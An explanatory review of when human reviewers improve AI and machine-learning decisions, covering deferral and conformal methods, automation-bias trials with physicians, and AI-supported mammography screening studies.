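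Raising the threshold can make such differences worse. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a 2021 study by Jones and colleagues, which found that selective classification can raise average accuracy while widening gaps between groups. They add that people whose cases the system hands over may wait longer for a decision or never get one, so designers should compare coverage between groups as well as error rates.

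Rabanser shows that someone can also manipulate confidence scores to hide errors or deny service while accuracy stays high. A lender, for example, could give artificially low confidence to applications from people it didn't want as customers, and leave them waiting for a review. As a defence, Rabanser proposes combining calibration audits with cryptographic proof that the company ran the model it claims to have run.

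### When a higher threshold improves accuracy

Even without manipulation, a higher threshold can make the remaining answers worse. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) sets out when this can happen. Raising the threshold hands over the cases that score between the old threshold and the new one. If the system was more accurate on those cases than on the ones it keeps, the accuracy of the remaining answers falls. Doku calls such a range of scores an inversion zone. Accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, there are no inversion zones.

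A stricter condition, that expected accuracy never falls as the score rises, guarantees that there are no inversion zones. Doku admits that the conditions just require confidence to mean what it is supposed to mean. Designers can still use the theorem as a test by sorting recent cases with known answers into bins by score and checking whether accuracy rises from each bin to the next.

Doku ran this test on 10,000 hospital stays, which software had to sort into 12 care pathways as a step towards authorising treatment. The condition held, as accuracy rose through all five ranges of scores, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. Without a threshold, the software was right 34.8% of the time. Keeping only the 8% of cases with the highest scores raised accuracy to 86.4%, but the system would then have to send the other 92% to a person. Keeping only the top 0.9% raised accuracy to 98.6%.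 The pathways were also groupings that an algorithm had extracted from the records, so the test was quite different from a real triage decision.

The hospital scores had an expected calibration error of 0.032 overall, but 0.070 for patients with sparse records and 0.037 for the rest. The overall figure makes the system look better calibrated than it does in either group. This can happen because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other when their cases share a bin, and because smaller groups give noisier estimates.

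In three sets of online shopping data, customers with higher scores were more likely to buy. In one set, when a formula with hand-picked weights produced the scores, the low-scoring group bought more often (9.3%) than the middle group (6.9%). A model trained on the same data removed this inversion. These results are weaker evidence about human checks because Doku counted purchases, not correct decisions.

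The condition failed in a test with film ratings. Doku trained a model on earlier ratings to predict later ones, and treated a prediction as more trustworthy when both the viewer and the film had more past ratings. Dropping the least trusted 10% of predictions lowered the typical error from 1.027 stars to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, which is worse than dropping none. The same kind of trust score worked for new viewers, where the error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 as the model dropped more predictions.

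According to Doku, a count of past ratings shows where data is missing, but not where tastes have changed. A viewer with 500 old ratings has a high score even if she has stopped watching horror films. A food app that bases its confidence on how often a user has logged a dish would have the same weakness when the user changes the recipe.

Doku also tried to fix the problem by updating the thresholds on recent ratings, and reports that this made the average error slightly worse (1.032 stars with updating and 1.028 without, when dropping 15% of predictions). But nearly all of that difference came from the first of four periods, when there were no recent ratings to update from. In the other three, updating made almost no difference, which makes sense if the ranking itself was wrong.

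Changing the score worked better. Doku trained five versions of the model and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. With 25% of predictions dropped, this reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001. A score based only on the recency of the ratings also helped, but less. Adding the number of ratings made this score worse, because the misleading count dominated it.

Doku recommends against training a model to spot exceptional cases, since the model became noticeably worse at this on new data. That advice seems too strong, because in the same film test a model trained to predict large errors did better than the count of ratings and came second only to the five-model method. The evidence about changed conditions is also thin, as Doku acknowledges, because it comes mainly from one split of one set of film ratings and differences of about a hundredth of a star. Nobody used any of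 these systems on live cases.

### Answer sets with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any classifier and needs only a sample of cases with known answers. Suppose the food app's designers have 999 such photographs and want the set to contain the right food 90% of the time:

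1. For each photograph, take the probability that the classifier gave to the correct food and subtract it from 1. The result is large when the right answer looked unlikely.
2. Sort the 999 results and find the 900th smallest, which is 90% of 999 + 1. Suppose it is 0.82.
3. For a new photograph, include every food whose result would be no more than 0.82. That means every food with a probability of at least 0.18.

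For the tofu lunch, the rice (0.96) and the beans (0.93) each get a set with one food. The cubes get a set with two, chicken (0.74) and tofu (0.21). The app can accept the rice and beans and ask "chicken or tofu?" about the cubes, which is a much better question than "is this chicken?". A poor classifier can also meet the guarantee, but its sets will be longer, so the app will ask more questions.

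The guarantee is an average over all cases. It doesn't promise 90% for each user or each type of food, so sets could be right 95% of the time for common dishes and 70% for unfamiliar ones. (Statisticians call this hit rate "coverage", which is a different quantity from the share of cases a machine decides alone.)

The method also doesn't guarantee that 90% of the answers accepted without a human check are right. Out of 1,000 photographs, it allows about 100 sets that omit the right food. If 600 sets contain only one food and all the misses are among them, about one in six of the accepted labels is wrong. A designer who wants to limit errors among accepted answers should use a method that targets selective risk directly, such as the algorithm that Jürgens and colleagues used.

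The guarantee no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the sample. It requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new phone camera, a Christmas menu or a launch in another country could each break this condition without any visible change in the app. Doku notes that statisticians have developed versions for data that changes over time, which adjust the calibration as new answers arrive. These versions need a steady supply of correct answers, which a food app gets only if users correct its mistakes.

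### Learning to defer

A low score suggests that the machine may be wrong, but not that a person would do better. Learning to defer compares the two. It hands a case over when

machine's expected error > person's expected error + cost of asking

In the insurance example, the examiner could make mistakes, but her error rates were the same for every claim. In learning to defer, the person's expected error can differ from case to case. The fraud method of Alves and colleagues is a form of learning to defer.

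Suppose a wrong entry carries a penalty of 1 and asking the user a question carries a penalty of 0.05. The app has to identify a meal's main ingredient, classify the portion as small, medium or large, and determine whether the salad has dressing.

| Question | Machine right | User right | Loss if machine decides | Loss if user decides | Learning to defer | 80% confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
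| Ingredient | 70% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | Ask | Ask |
| Portion | 70% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 | Don't ask | Ask |
| Dressing | 92% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 | Ask | Don't ask |

With a threshold of 80%, the system asks the user about the portion, where the user's answer is worse than the machine's, but not about the dressing, where a question would be worth the trouble. Over 100 such meals, the total loss is equivalent to 46 errors with learning to defer, 63 with the threshold, and 61 if the system asks about everything. In this example, the threshold is therefore slightly worse than asking about everything.

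The decision about the dressing is close. If a question cost more than 0.07, or if users were right only 96% of the time, the app shouldn't ask. To use the rule when the decision is this close, a designer has to know the accuracy of both the machine and the user to within a couple of percentage points.

### Training the classifier and the rejector together

The most direct way to apply the rule is to train a classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the person will be wrong, and compare the two error estimates for each case. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the classifier then can't adapt to the person. A small model that can't be good at everything may use its capacity on ingredients, which the user would have identified anyway, instead of getting better at portions.

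They therefore train the classifier together with a rejector, which assigns each case to the machine or the user. The aim is to minimise the error rate of the whole system, which counts both the machine's errors on the cases it keeps and the user's errors on the cases it hands over. The rejector receives only the classifier's input, so it has to estimate from the photograph whether the user is likely to know the answer, without any information about what she knows.

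Mozannar and colleagues proved that finding a good pair of classifier and rejector can be very hard even in a simple setting. In their setting, the classifier and the rejector each divide the cases with a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions), and some such pair makes no errors at all. A computer can efficiently find a perfect line when there is no rejector, but when there is one, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does even slightly better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that NP and RP are different, which means that randomised algorithms cannot quickly solve a large class of problems that mathematicians believe to be intractable.

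This is a result about the worst case, and it leaves room for methods that work well on ordinary data. Mozannar and colleagues offer two. The first turns the task into an optimisation problem that a commercial solver can solve exactly, but only for data sets of moderate size. The second is a training objective for larger models, including neural networks. It gives every possible label a score, *s*, and adds one more score for "hand over". For each training example, the objective is

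−2 log [(exp(*s* for the correct label) + *k* × exp(*s* for handing over)) / sum of exp(*s*) over all options]

Here *k* is 1 if the person got that example right and 0 if not. Training always rewards the correct label, and it rewards handing over equally only if the person was right, so the classifier doesn't have to learn cases that the person can handle.

On artificial data where a perfect pair existed, both methods came close to zero errors, while all the earlier ones failed. In a noisier version with 1,000 training examples, the best possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact method reached 11.2%, the new objective 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%. The advantage mostly disappeared on five real data sets, including chest X-rays and hateful posts, where the new objective was about as good as the best existing method for each. Combinations of human and machine often beat either alone,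 but the "human" was a set of recorded labels, not a person deciding the cases the system handed over.

Joint training has a practical drawback. The classifier may be bad at the cases it was trained to hand over, which makes it a poor substitute when the reviewer is off sick. In Mozannar and colleagues' method, adding an ordinary training objective that rewards correct labels on every case can reduce this problem. A company that can't guarantee a reviewer should probably add that objective or keep an ordinary classifier.

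The method also needs unusual training data, in which each example includes both the correct answer and the answer of the person who will review cases. For a chest X-ray, the correct answer might be the consensus of three radiologists, and the reviewer can't be one of them. If a hospital wants the system to choose between several reviewers, it needs answers from each one.

*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reduces the need for known correct answers by training the system on a consensus of the experts' labels and the classifier's predictions. This is practical where no definitive test exists. But if all the experts make the same mistake, the consensus will contain it, and the system will learn to treat them as reliable.

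### A conformal alternative without training

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, avoid training a rejector. They build a conformal set of answers for each case and accept the machine's answer if the set contains only one answer. Otherwise, they send the case to the expert who has been best at telling the answers in the set apart. For example, if the set contains chicken and tofu, the case goes to the expert who confuses those two least often, even if another expert is better at classifying food overall.

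A test of this method used CIFAR10-H, a collection of small images of ten kinds of object, with labels from 2,571 people. In the best result, the classifier alone was right 92.4% of the time, and the classifier and people combined were right 99.6% of the time. Sending every image to the most accurate person who had labelled it gave 98.95%. With the same classifier, choosing the expert with the best overall record gave 99.0%, less than choosing experts by their record on the remaining answers.

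Bary and colleagues say that their method cuts the experts' workload by a factor of up to 11, but this factor is the number of images per expert consulted. The system still sent about 5,600 of 9,000 images to people, so coverage was only 37%. Each person's load was light because roughly 1,300 people shared the work. A clinic with four radiologists would see a much smaller benefit.

The second test used images in 16 categories, and the classifiers were already more accurate than the people. But the people had labelled distorted versions of the images while the classifiers saw clean ones, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is better at the task. The largest gain in accuracy was from 97.5% to 98.6%, with people seeing around 11 of 200 images. In both tests, the researchers report results at the error setting that gave the highest accuracy. A designer has to choose the setting before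 seeing the results, so would probably get slightly lower accuracy.

The training-free method also needs labels. When Bary and colleagues had each expert's results on only about 15 images of each type, or 150 in total, the method was less accurate than the best expert. It also assumes that an expert is equally good at all images of the same type. This would be wrong for a dietitian who recognises tofu in a stir-fry but not in a curry, a difference that some trained methods could learn.

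The approach coped well with weaker experts. When only the least accurate quarter of people were available, its lead over the best of them grew from 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The system also relied more on the classifier then, because the best error setting produced smaller answer sets.

### Changing staff and limited capacity

Bary and colleagues note that a standard learning-to-defer system is trained around a particular team of experts, so it has to be retrained to keep its performance when experts leave or their skills change. Earlier studies used between 700 and 179,200 labelled examples for training, often several thousand, and many methods need the experts to label all of them. With the conformal method, a hospital can add a new radiologist once it has a record of her answers on cases where the correct answer is known.

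Researchers are trying to make trained systems adapt to changing experts as well. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, lists this as ongoing work. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) updates the system as cases arrive, and tests it with experts whose availability changes and whose accuracy drifts between perfect and random. These changes are more extreme than most teams would produce, but they are simulated.

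Keeping the number of handed-over cases within a team's capacity is a separate difficulty. In principle, a designer can control this number by changing the penalty for asking a person, but Zhang and colleagues report that small changes to the penalty during training often push coverage to 0% or 100%. Researchers usually avoid this problem by training once, sorting the test cases by how strongly the system favours handing them over, and then adjusting the threshold. But a working system can't sort cases that haven't arrived yet. Zhang and colleagues also found that one method produced quite different curves depending on the coverage it was trained for, so a single curve can make a system look better than it would be at the coverage that matches a team's capacity.

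One solution is to set in advance the share of cases the system decides alone, called its coverage, and penalise it during training if it hands over too many. The system can also combine its own answer with an expert's instead of choosing between them. In a test with artificial experts, this method's accuracy averaged 88.9% across coverage levels, compared with 81.2% for the best alternative. With labels from real radiologists, the gap was smaller, at 91.5% against 90.1%.

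A fixed coverage still can't adjust when reviewers are busier than usual, such as on a busy Monday. As in the insurance example, a longer queue makes each review cost more. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of handing over a case as depending on how busy the reviewers are at that moment. In the meal example, if a reviewer as accurate as the user answered the three questions, and a long queue raised the cost from 0.05 to 0.10, the system should answer the dressing question itself and hand over only the ingredient question.

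A system that learns from its reviewers gets their answers only for the cases it hands over, and often late. If it wrongly treats a type of case as safe to decide without review, it stops handing over those cases and gets no evidence of the mistake. Auditing a random sample of the cases the system keeps would reveal the mistake.

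## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct outputs. She removes 120 errors and adds 98, leaving 178. At the insurer's price of £1 per review, that is about £455 for each net error removed.

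Her 1% does so much damage because correct outputs are far more common than wrong ones. She breaks even when

catch rate × share of outputs that are wrong = overturn rate × share that are right

If 2% of the machine's outputs are wrong and a reviewer overturns 1% of the correct ones, she has to catch 49% of the errors to keep the total from rising. If she catches 60% of the errors but overturns 1.3% of the correct outputs, she adds more errors than she removes.

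The same reviewer can help with one system and do harm with a better one:

| Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Errors removed | Errors added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 80 | 880 |
| 500 | 300 | 95 | 295 |
| 200 | 120 | 98 | 178 |
| 100 | 60 | 99 | 139 |

She stops being useful when the system makes fewer than about 164 errors in 10,000. A company that halves its software's errors from 200 to 100 and leaves the review step alone will still see an improvement, from 178 to 139, and may not realise that the software alone would have done better. (The table counts all errors equally, whereas the insurer would weight them by cost.)

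Few organisations know either rate for their own reviewers, because in daily work nobody has a list of the outputs that were wrong. Researchers plant errors so that they know which outputs are wrong.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual sources. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group each physician was in then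 scored both the reasoning and the diagnoses.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 percentage points. The trial's headline result is a larger loss of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), estimated with a statistical model that adjusts for other influences on the scores. With only 22 people in each group, chance can easily put more of the stronger physicians in one group. Since the adjustment widened the gap, the group given flawed advice would presumably have scored slightly higher than the other if both had received the same advice. The adjustment also widened the gap in the share of cases with the right first-choice diagnosis, from 14.4 points to 18.3.

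Both figures understate how much a wrong recommendation lowers scores, because three of the six recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If scores on those three cases didn't change, the loss on the other three was about 23 points before adjustment and 28 after. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

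Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information has this effect. A doctor who receives a mistaken laboratory report will also do worse, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial can't rule this out. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap between the groups' scores as stronger automation bias, so it counts any loss as bias. No group received the same errors from a human colleague. No group worked without advice either, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the help the other group got from good advice.

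Trained physicians let planted errors through, whatever the psychological cause. For a designer, the cause matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger. If wrong information misleads people whether a person or a machine supplies it, a warning about machines will do little, and the reviewer needs other evidence to check the answer against.

### Doctors who could see that the machine was wrong

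*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which 223 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

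In the experiment with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients but only 56% of the "low" ones, so the "low" group had about five fewer recoveries per 30 patients than the "high" group. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" patients, when the correct rating was 50 for both. The average physician had given the drug to about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones and had seen roughly 70% of each group recover, which contradicted the labels.

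For the other 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. These physicians gave it to 78% of "high" patients and 37% of "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero. By the time they gave these ratings, the average physician had left about 25 patients untreated and seen about 18 of them recover.

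The AI's labels explain only part of that overestimate. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and no physicians did the task without labels for comparison. The labels do explain the gap of about 20 points between two groups of patients who responded identically. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI made no significant difference to how they used the drug, so recruiting sceptical reviewers may not help much.

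Vinas and colleagues admit that following the labels might have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease, the instructions left open whether anyone had validated the AI, and medical training teaches doctors to rely on established classifications. The participants also came from a survey platform and reported their own profession. Even so, these physicians had better feedback than most reviewers, such as claims examiners, who rarely find out straight away whether they were right.

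### Doctors whose machine got worse

A system that has worked well can fail after an update or a change of equipment, and the reviewer is supposed to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated such a failure with 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors). The participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in testing. The researchers edited the advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had malfunctioned.

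The AI got nine of the ten answers right, but participants who had its advice were right only 81% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. They overturned somewhere between almost 10% of its correct answers, if nobody caught its one error, and about 21%, if everybody did. That is at least nine times the overturn rate in the opening example, although doctors who have to make the diagnosis themselves will probably disagree with the machine more often than those who check finished outputs.

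When every answer the machine gave was wrong, participants were right 58% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, this means they caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and their accuracy at that point barely changed across the four sets of recordings. Once the AI's accuracy had dropped to 60% or below, participants with its advice were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than participants working alone. A hospital that compared its doctors only with the software would have concluded that the human check was working, even though the software was making the doctors less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues therefore recommend deciding beforehand what counts as success, such as beating the AI or doing no worse than the person alone.

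After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Their average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants who answered first also became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants took disagreement with the machine as a reason to doubt themselves.

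In practice, a malfunction would probably be subtler than a drop to zero within 40 recordings, and doctors would know more about the patient. The recordings always came in the same order of decline, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. Participants' experience made no difference, which weakens the objection that too many of them were students.

### Where dividing the work did well

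These results fit the Vaccaro review of 2024, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Researchers still disagree about what the review implies, and Vinas and colleagues cite it as evidence that combinations can beat both. The heart-sound study also found that which of the two is better can change within 40 cases, for the same people doing the same task. Large studies of breast screening give more reason for hope because they tested a different arrangement, in which software helps decide how much human attention each scan gets.

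Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. In the MASAI trial, AI software scored each scan for risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the scans with a low or intermediate score and two read those with a high score. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to this arrangement and 52,872 to ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

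*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. It counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Radiologists missed some of these at screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial achieved its aim of showing that AI support was no worse. Screening with AI support also found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, and both groups had 98.5% of healthy women correctly cleared, as epocrates reports.

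An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The gain was not clear at first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 per 1,000 against 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

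PRAIM, a German study, was larger but had no random assignment. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose, scan by scan, whether to use a viewer with AI support. The viewer tagged more than half of the scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists who found nothing suspicious in a scan the software rated as highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it.

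In MASAI, chance decided which women's scans went through the software, so the two groups should have been alike in everything else. In PRAIM the radiologists decided, and they used the AI viewer more for scans that the software had tagged as normal. These made up 59% of the AI group and 53% of the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the results, and the correction changes the picture a good deal:

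| Per 1,000 women | With AI, uncorrected | Without AI, uncorrected | With AI, corrected | Without AI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The claim that AI support found more cancers without recalling more women therefore depends on the correction. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to a comparison in which the AI could have had no effect, and the estimated effect was close to zero (0.8%), as it should be. The study's authors include people affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software. But PRAIM shows what happens in ordinary work with many radiologists and five makes of scanner, which a trial in one Swedish programme can't do. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* calls MASAI the only randomised trial of AI-supported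 mammography screening to have reported results, so the two studies are best read together.

Neither study measured how often radiologists caught the software's errors. Both compared radiologists who had software with radiologists who didn't, and neither had a group in which the software decided alone. They show that software can improve radiologists' readings, but not whether radiologists make the software safer. The task may also be unusually well suited to human checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software points to a place in an image. A radiologist can look at that place and judge for herself. Someone reading a well-written but wrong diagnosis has nothing so definite to inspect.

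### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

In the heart-sound study, making participants commit to their own answer first did not stop them from anchoring on the AI's. They did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer from the start, and when the AI was wrong every time, they ended up right in only 52% of cases, compared with 65% for the other group. The mismatched pictures can't explain the 52%, because the participants' first answers, given for the same recordings with the same pictures, were about as accurate as before. Their accuracy fell when they switched from correct answers to the AI's wrong ones.

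Radiologists who used PRAIM's safety net also read each scan before the software interrupted, with good results. The alert appeared for 2,233 scans. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. But the software was catching the radiologists' errors, and the alert appeared only when it had classified a scan as suspicious and the radiologist had not. These results are therefore weak evidence that judging first helps a person catch the software's errors.

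*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a pilot with 185 medical students, offers even weaker evidence on whether reviewers catch the machine's errors. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy rose, but it would also have risen if they had copied a good chatbot without thinking.

A stricter version of the same idea is to hide the machine's answer from reviewers entirely. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without knowing the AI's result. Any scan with an AI risk score above a set threshold went to a meeting of radiologists, even if both readers had passed it. This did better than conventional reading. No radiologist had to disagree with the AI on their own, but the programme had to pay for both readers and the meeting.

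Collecting first answers can also reveal a drop in the AI's accuracy. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time without help and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. On a two-way choice, she will disagree with a 90% accurate AI in 26% of cases. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, they will disagree in 44%. She may not notice the change, as most of Schlicker's participants didn't, but a hospital that stores her first answers could see it on a chart. Gaube and colleagues describe staff who do this kind of monitoring for a radiology department. They look for clusters of discrepancies and odd patterns after software updates, and can suspend the system.

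### Explanations and nudges

Showing reviewers a model's reasoning may not help them catch its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an earlier experiment in which clinicians received predictions from a deliberately biased model. Their accuracy dropped to 61.7% when they saw only the predictions and to 63.9% when they also saw explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

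Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The other was a rating of the particular recommendation, averaged from the judgements of three language models from different families and shown as a number and a traffic light. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without.

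This is the best evidence so far that reviewers can perform better against a flawed machine, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit might be too small to matter. The result comes from a preprint, and the data are not yet public. Because the physicians got both cues or neither, the trial can't show which one worked.

The traffic light probably had a larger effect because it added evidence about the specific case. A general accuracy figure may even do harm once it is out of date. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96% accuracy figure they quoted encouraged people to keep trusting a failing system.

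The term "nudge" also understates the intervention, which was a second opinion from three other models. Their task was fairly easy because the researchers had inserted the errors by hand, and the models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own errors, models trained on similar text may make the same ones and show a green light. The next trial should use errors that the system actually made.

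### Seeded errors, workload and practice

A manager could slip known errors into a reviewer's queue to keep her alert, but no trial appears to have tested whether this helps reviewers catch more real errors. *Do as AI say*, a study of how physicians respond to advice, contains the closest proposal. It suggests that users first work through selected cases that show where the system is strong and weak, but leaves open how to design this in practice.

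Seeding is already useful for measuring reviewers' performance, as in the experiments that planted errors to see what doctors let through. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, her true catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%. That is precise enough to show that she isn't catching 90%. Measuring how often she overturns correct outputs takes a larger sample, because a reviewer who overturns 1% of them will overturn only about two in 200. The seeded errors have to resemble real ones, and the company must withdraw any that she passes before they take effect.

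The evidence on workload is indirect too. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for real oversight: time to assess the outputs, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Asking for enough time is sensible, but nobody seems to have run a trial that gave reviewers different caseloads and counted the errors they caught. AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps by themselves, ask the user for permission along the way. When there is no limit on these requests, users who have to approve one after another stop paying attention to what they approve, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

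In PRAIM, radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a scan the software had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on an untagged one and 99 seconds when the safety net was involved. This saves time if the tags are right, but radiologists then spend the least time on scans with a cancer that the software has missed and tagged as normal.

Long use of automation may also erode the skill reviewers need to catch its errors. Mitchell and colleagues trace this worry to Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Schlicker and colleagues cite a large observational study from 2025 that looked at this risk among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people through the reviewing job and maintaining their skill in the task itself. That recommendation comes from a position paper,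 and no trial has yet shown that regular practice without the machine preserves the share of errors a reviewer catches.

In the heart-sound study, participants came to doubt themselves within 40 recordings while their unaided accuracy held up, which suggests that confidence may decline before skill does. Practice sessions in which reviewers learn the right answers afterwards would show them and their employer how good they still are. The sessions seem worth running for that alone, provided that they include cases like those that reach the review band and not just easy ones.

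### When to remove the reviewer

A commentary in BMJ (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare quality, points out that this relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they often don't do.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports critics' argument that physicians often reject accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions, so a human reviewer only adds noise where an AI is consistently better. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's proposal that regulators test medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians, and that experts audit random samples once it is in use. He argues that systems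 which don't need a clinician's constant attention could bring care to more people.

The scans that PRAIM's software tagged as normal are a good test of this position. Radiologists still read the 154,891 such scans in the AI group and sent 8,032 to a consensus meeting. As a result, 1,905 women were recalled, and 20 of them had cancer. About 94 women without cancer were recalled for each cancer found. At an average of 39 seconds per scan, a single reader would spend 84 hours on these scans per cancer. The safety net, by comparison, led to fewer than two false alarms for each cancer.

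Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the results if no radiologist had read the tagged scans. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group, instead of 17.6% more, and would have recalled 15.0% fewer women, instead of 2.5% fewer. For a programme short of radiologists, this is a strong argument for leaving those scans to the software and spending the radiologists' time on the others.

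This is still a calculation about an approach that nobody tried. The 20 cancers include only those that radiologists found, in scans they read quickly and knew to be tagged as normal. Before relying on the tag, a screening programme would need to count the interval cancers among women whose scans were tagged this way. It would also have to decide whether sparing nearly 1,900 healthy women a recall justifies missing 20 cancers, which depends on how it values each kind of error.

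The general test is to take a few hundred cases with known answers, drawn from those that would actually go to review, and compare the harm from errors made by the machine alone, the person alone and the two together. If the machine alone does best, the reviewer should be removed, provided that the law allows it and somebody else would notice if the machine broke down. If the person alone does best, the machine should be removed, which would have been the right decision for the heart sounds once the AI's accuracy had fallen to 60%.

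The condition about breakdowns matters because even a poor reviewer limits the damage. When the AI got every heart sound wrong, participants still got 58% right, and without them, none would have been right. But most of them never realised that the system was failing, so they couldn't be relied on to report it. An auditor who compared 50 random answers a week with a specialist's diagnosis would find about 5 errors while the AI was 90% accurate and about 20 if its accuracy fell to 60%. So before the reviewer leaves, the audit should be running and someone involved in it should have the authority to switch the system off.

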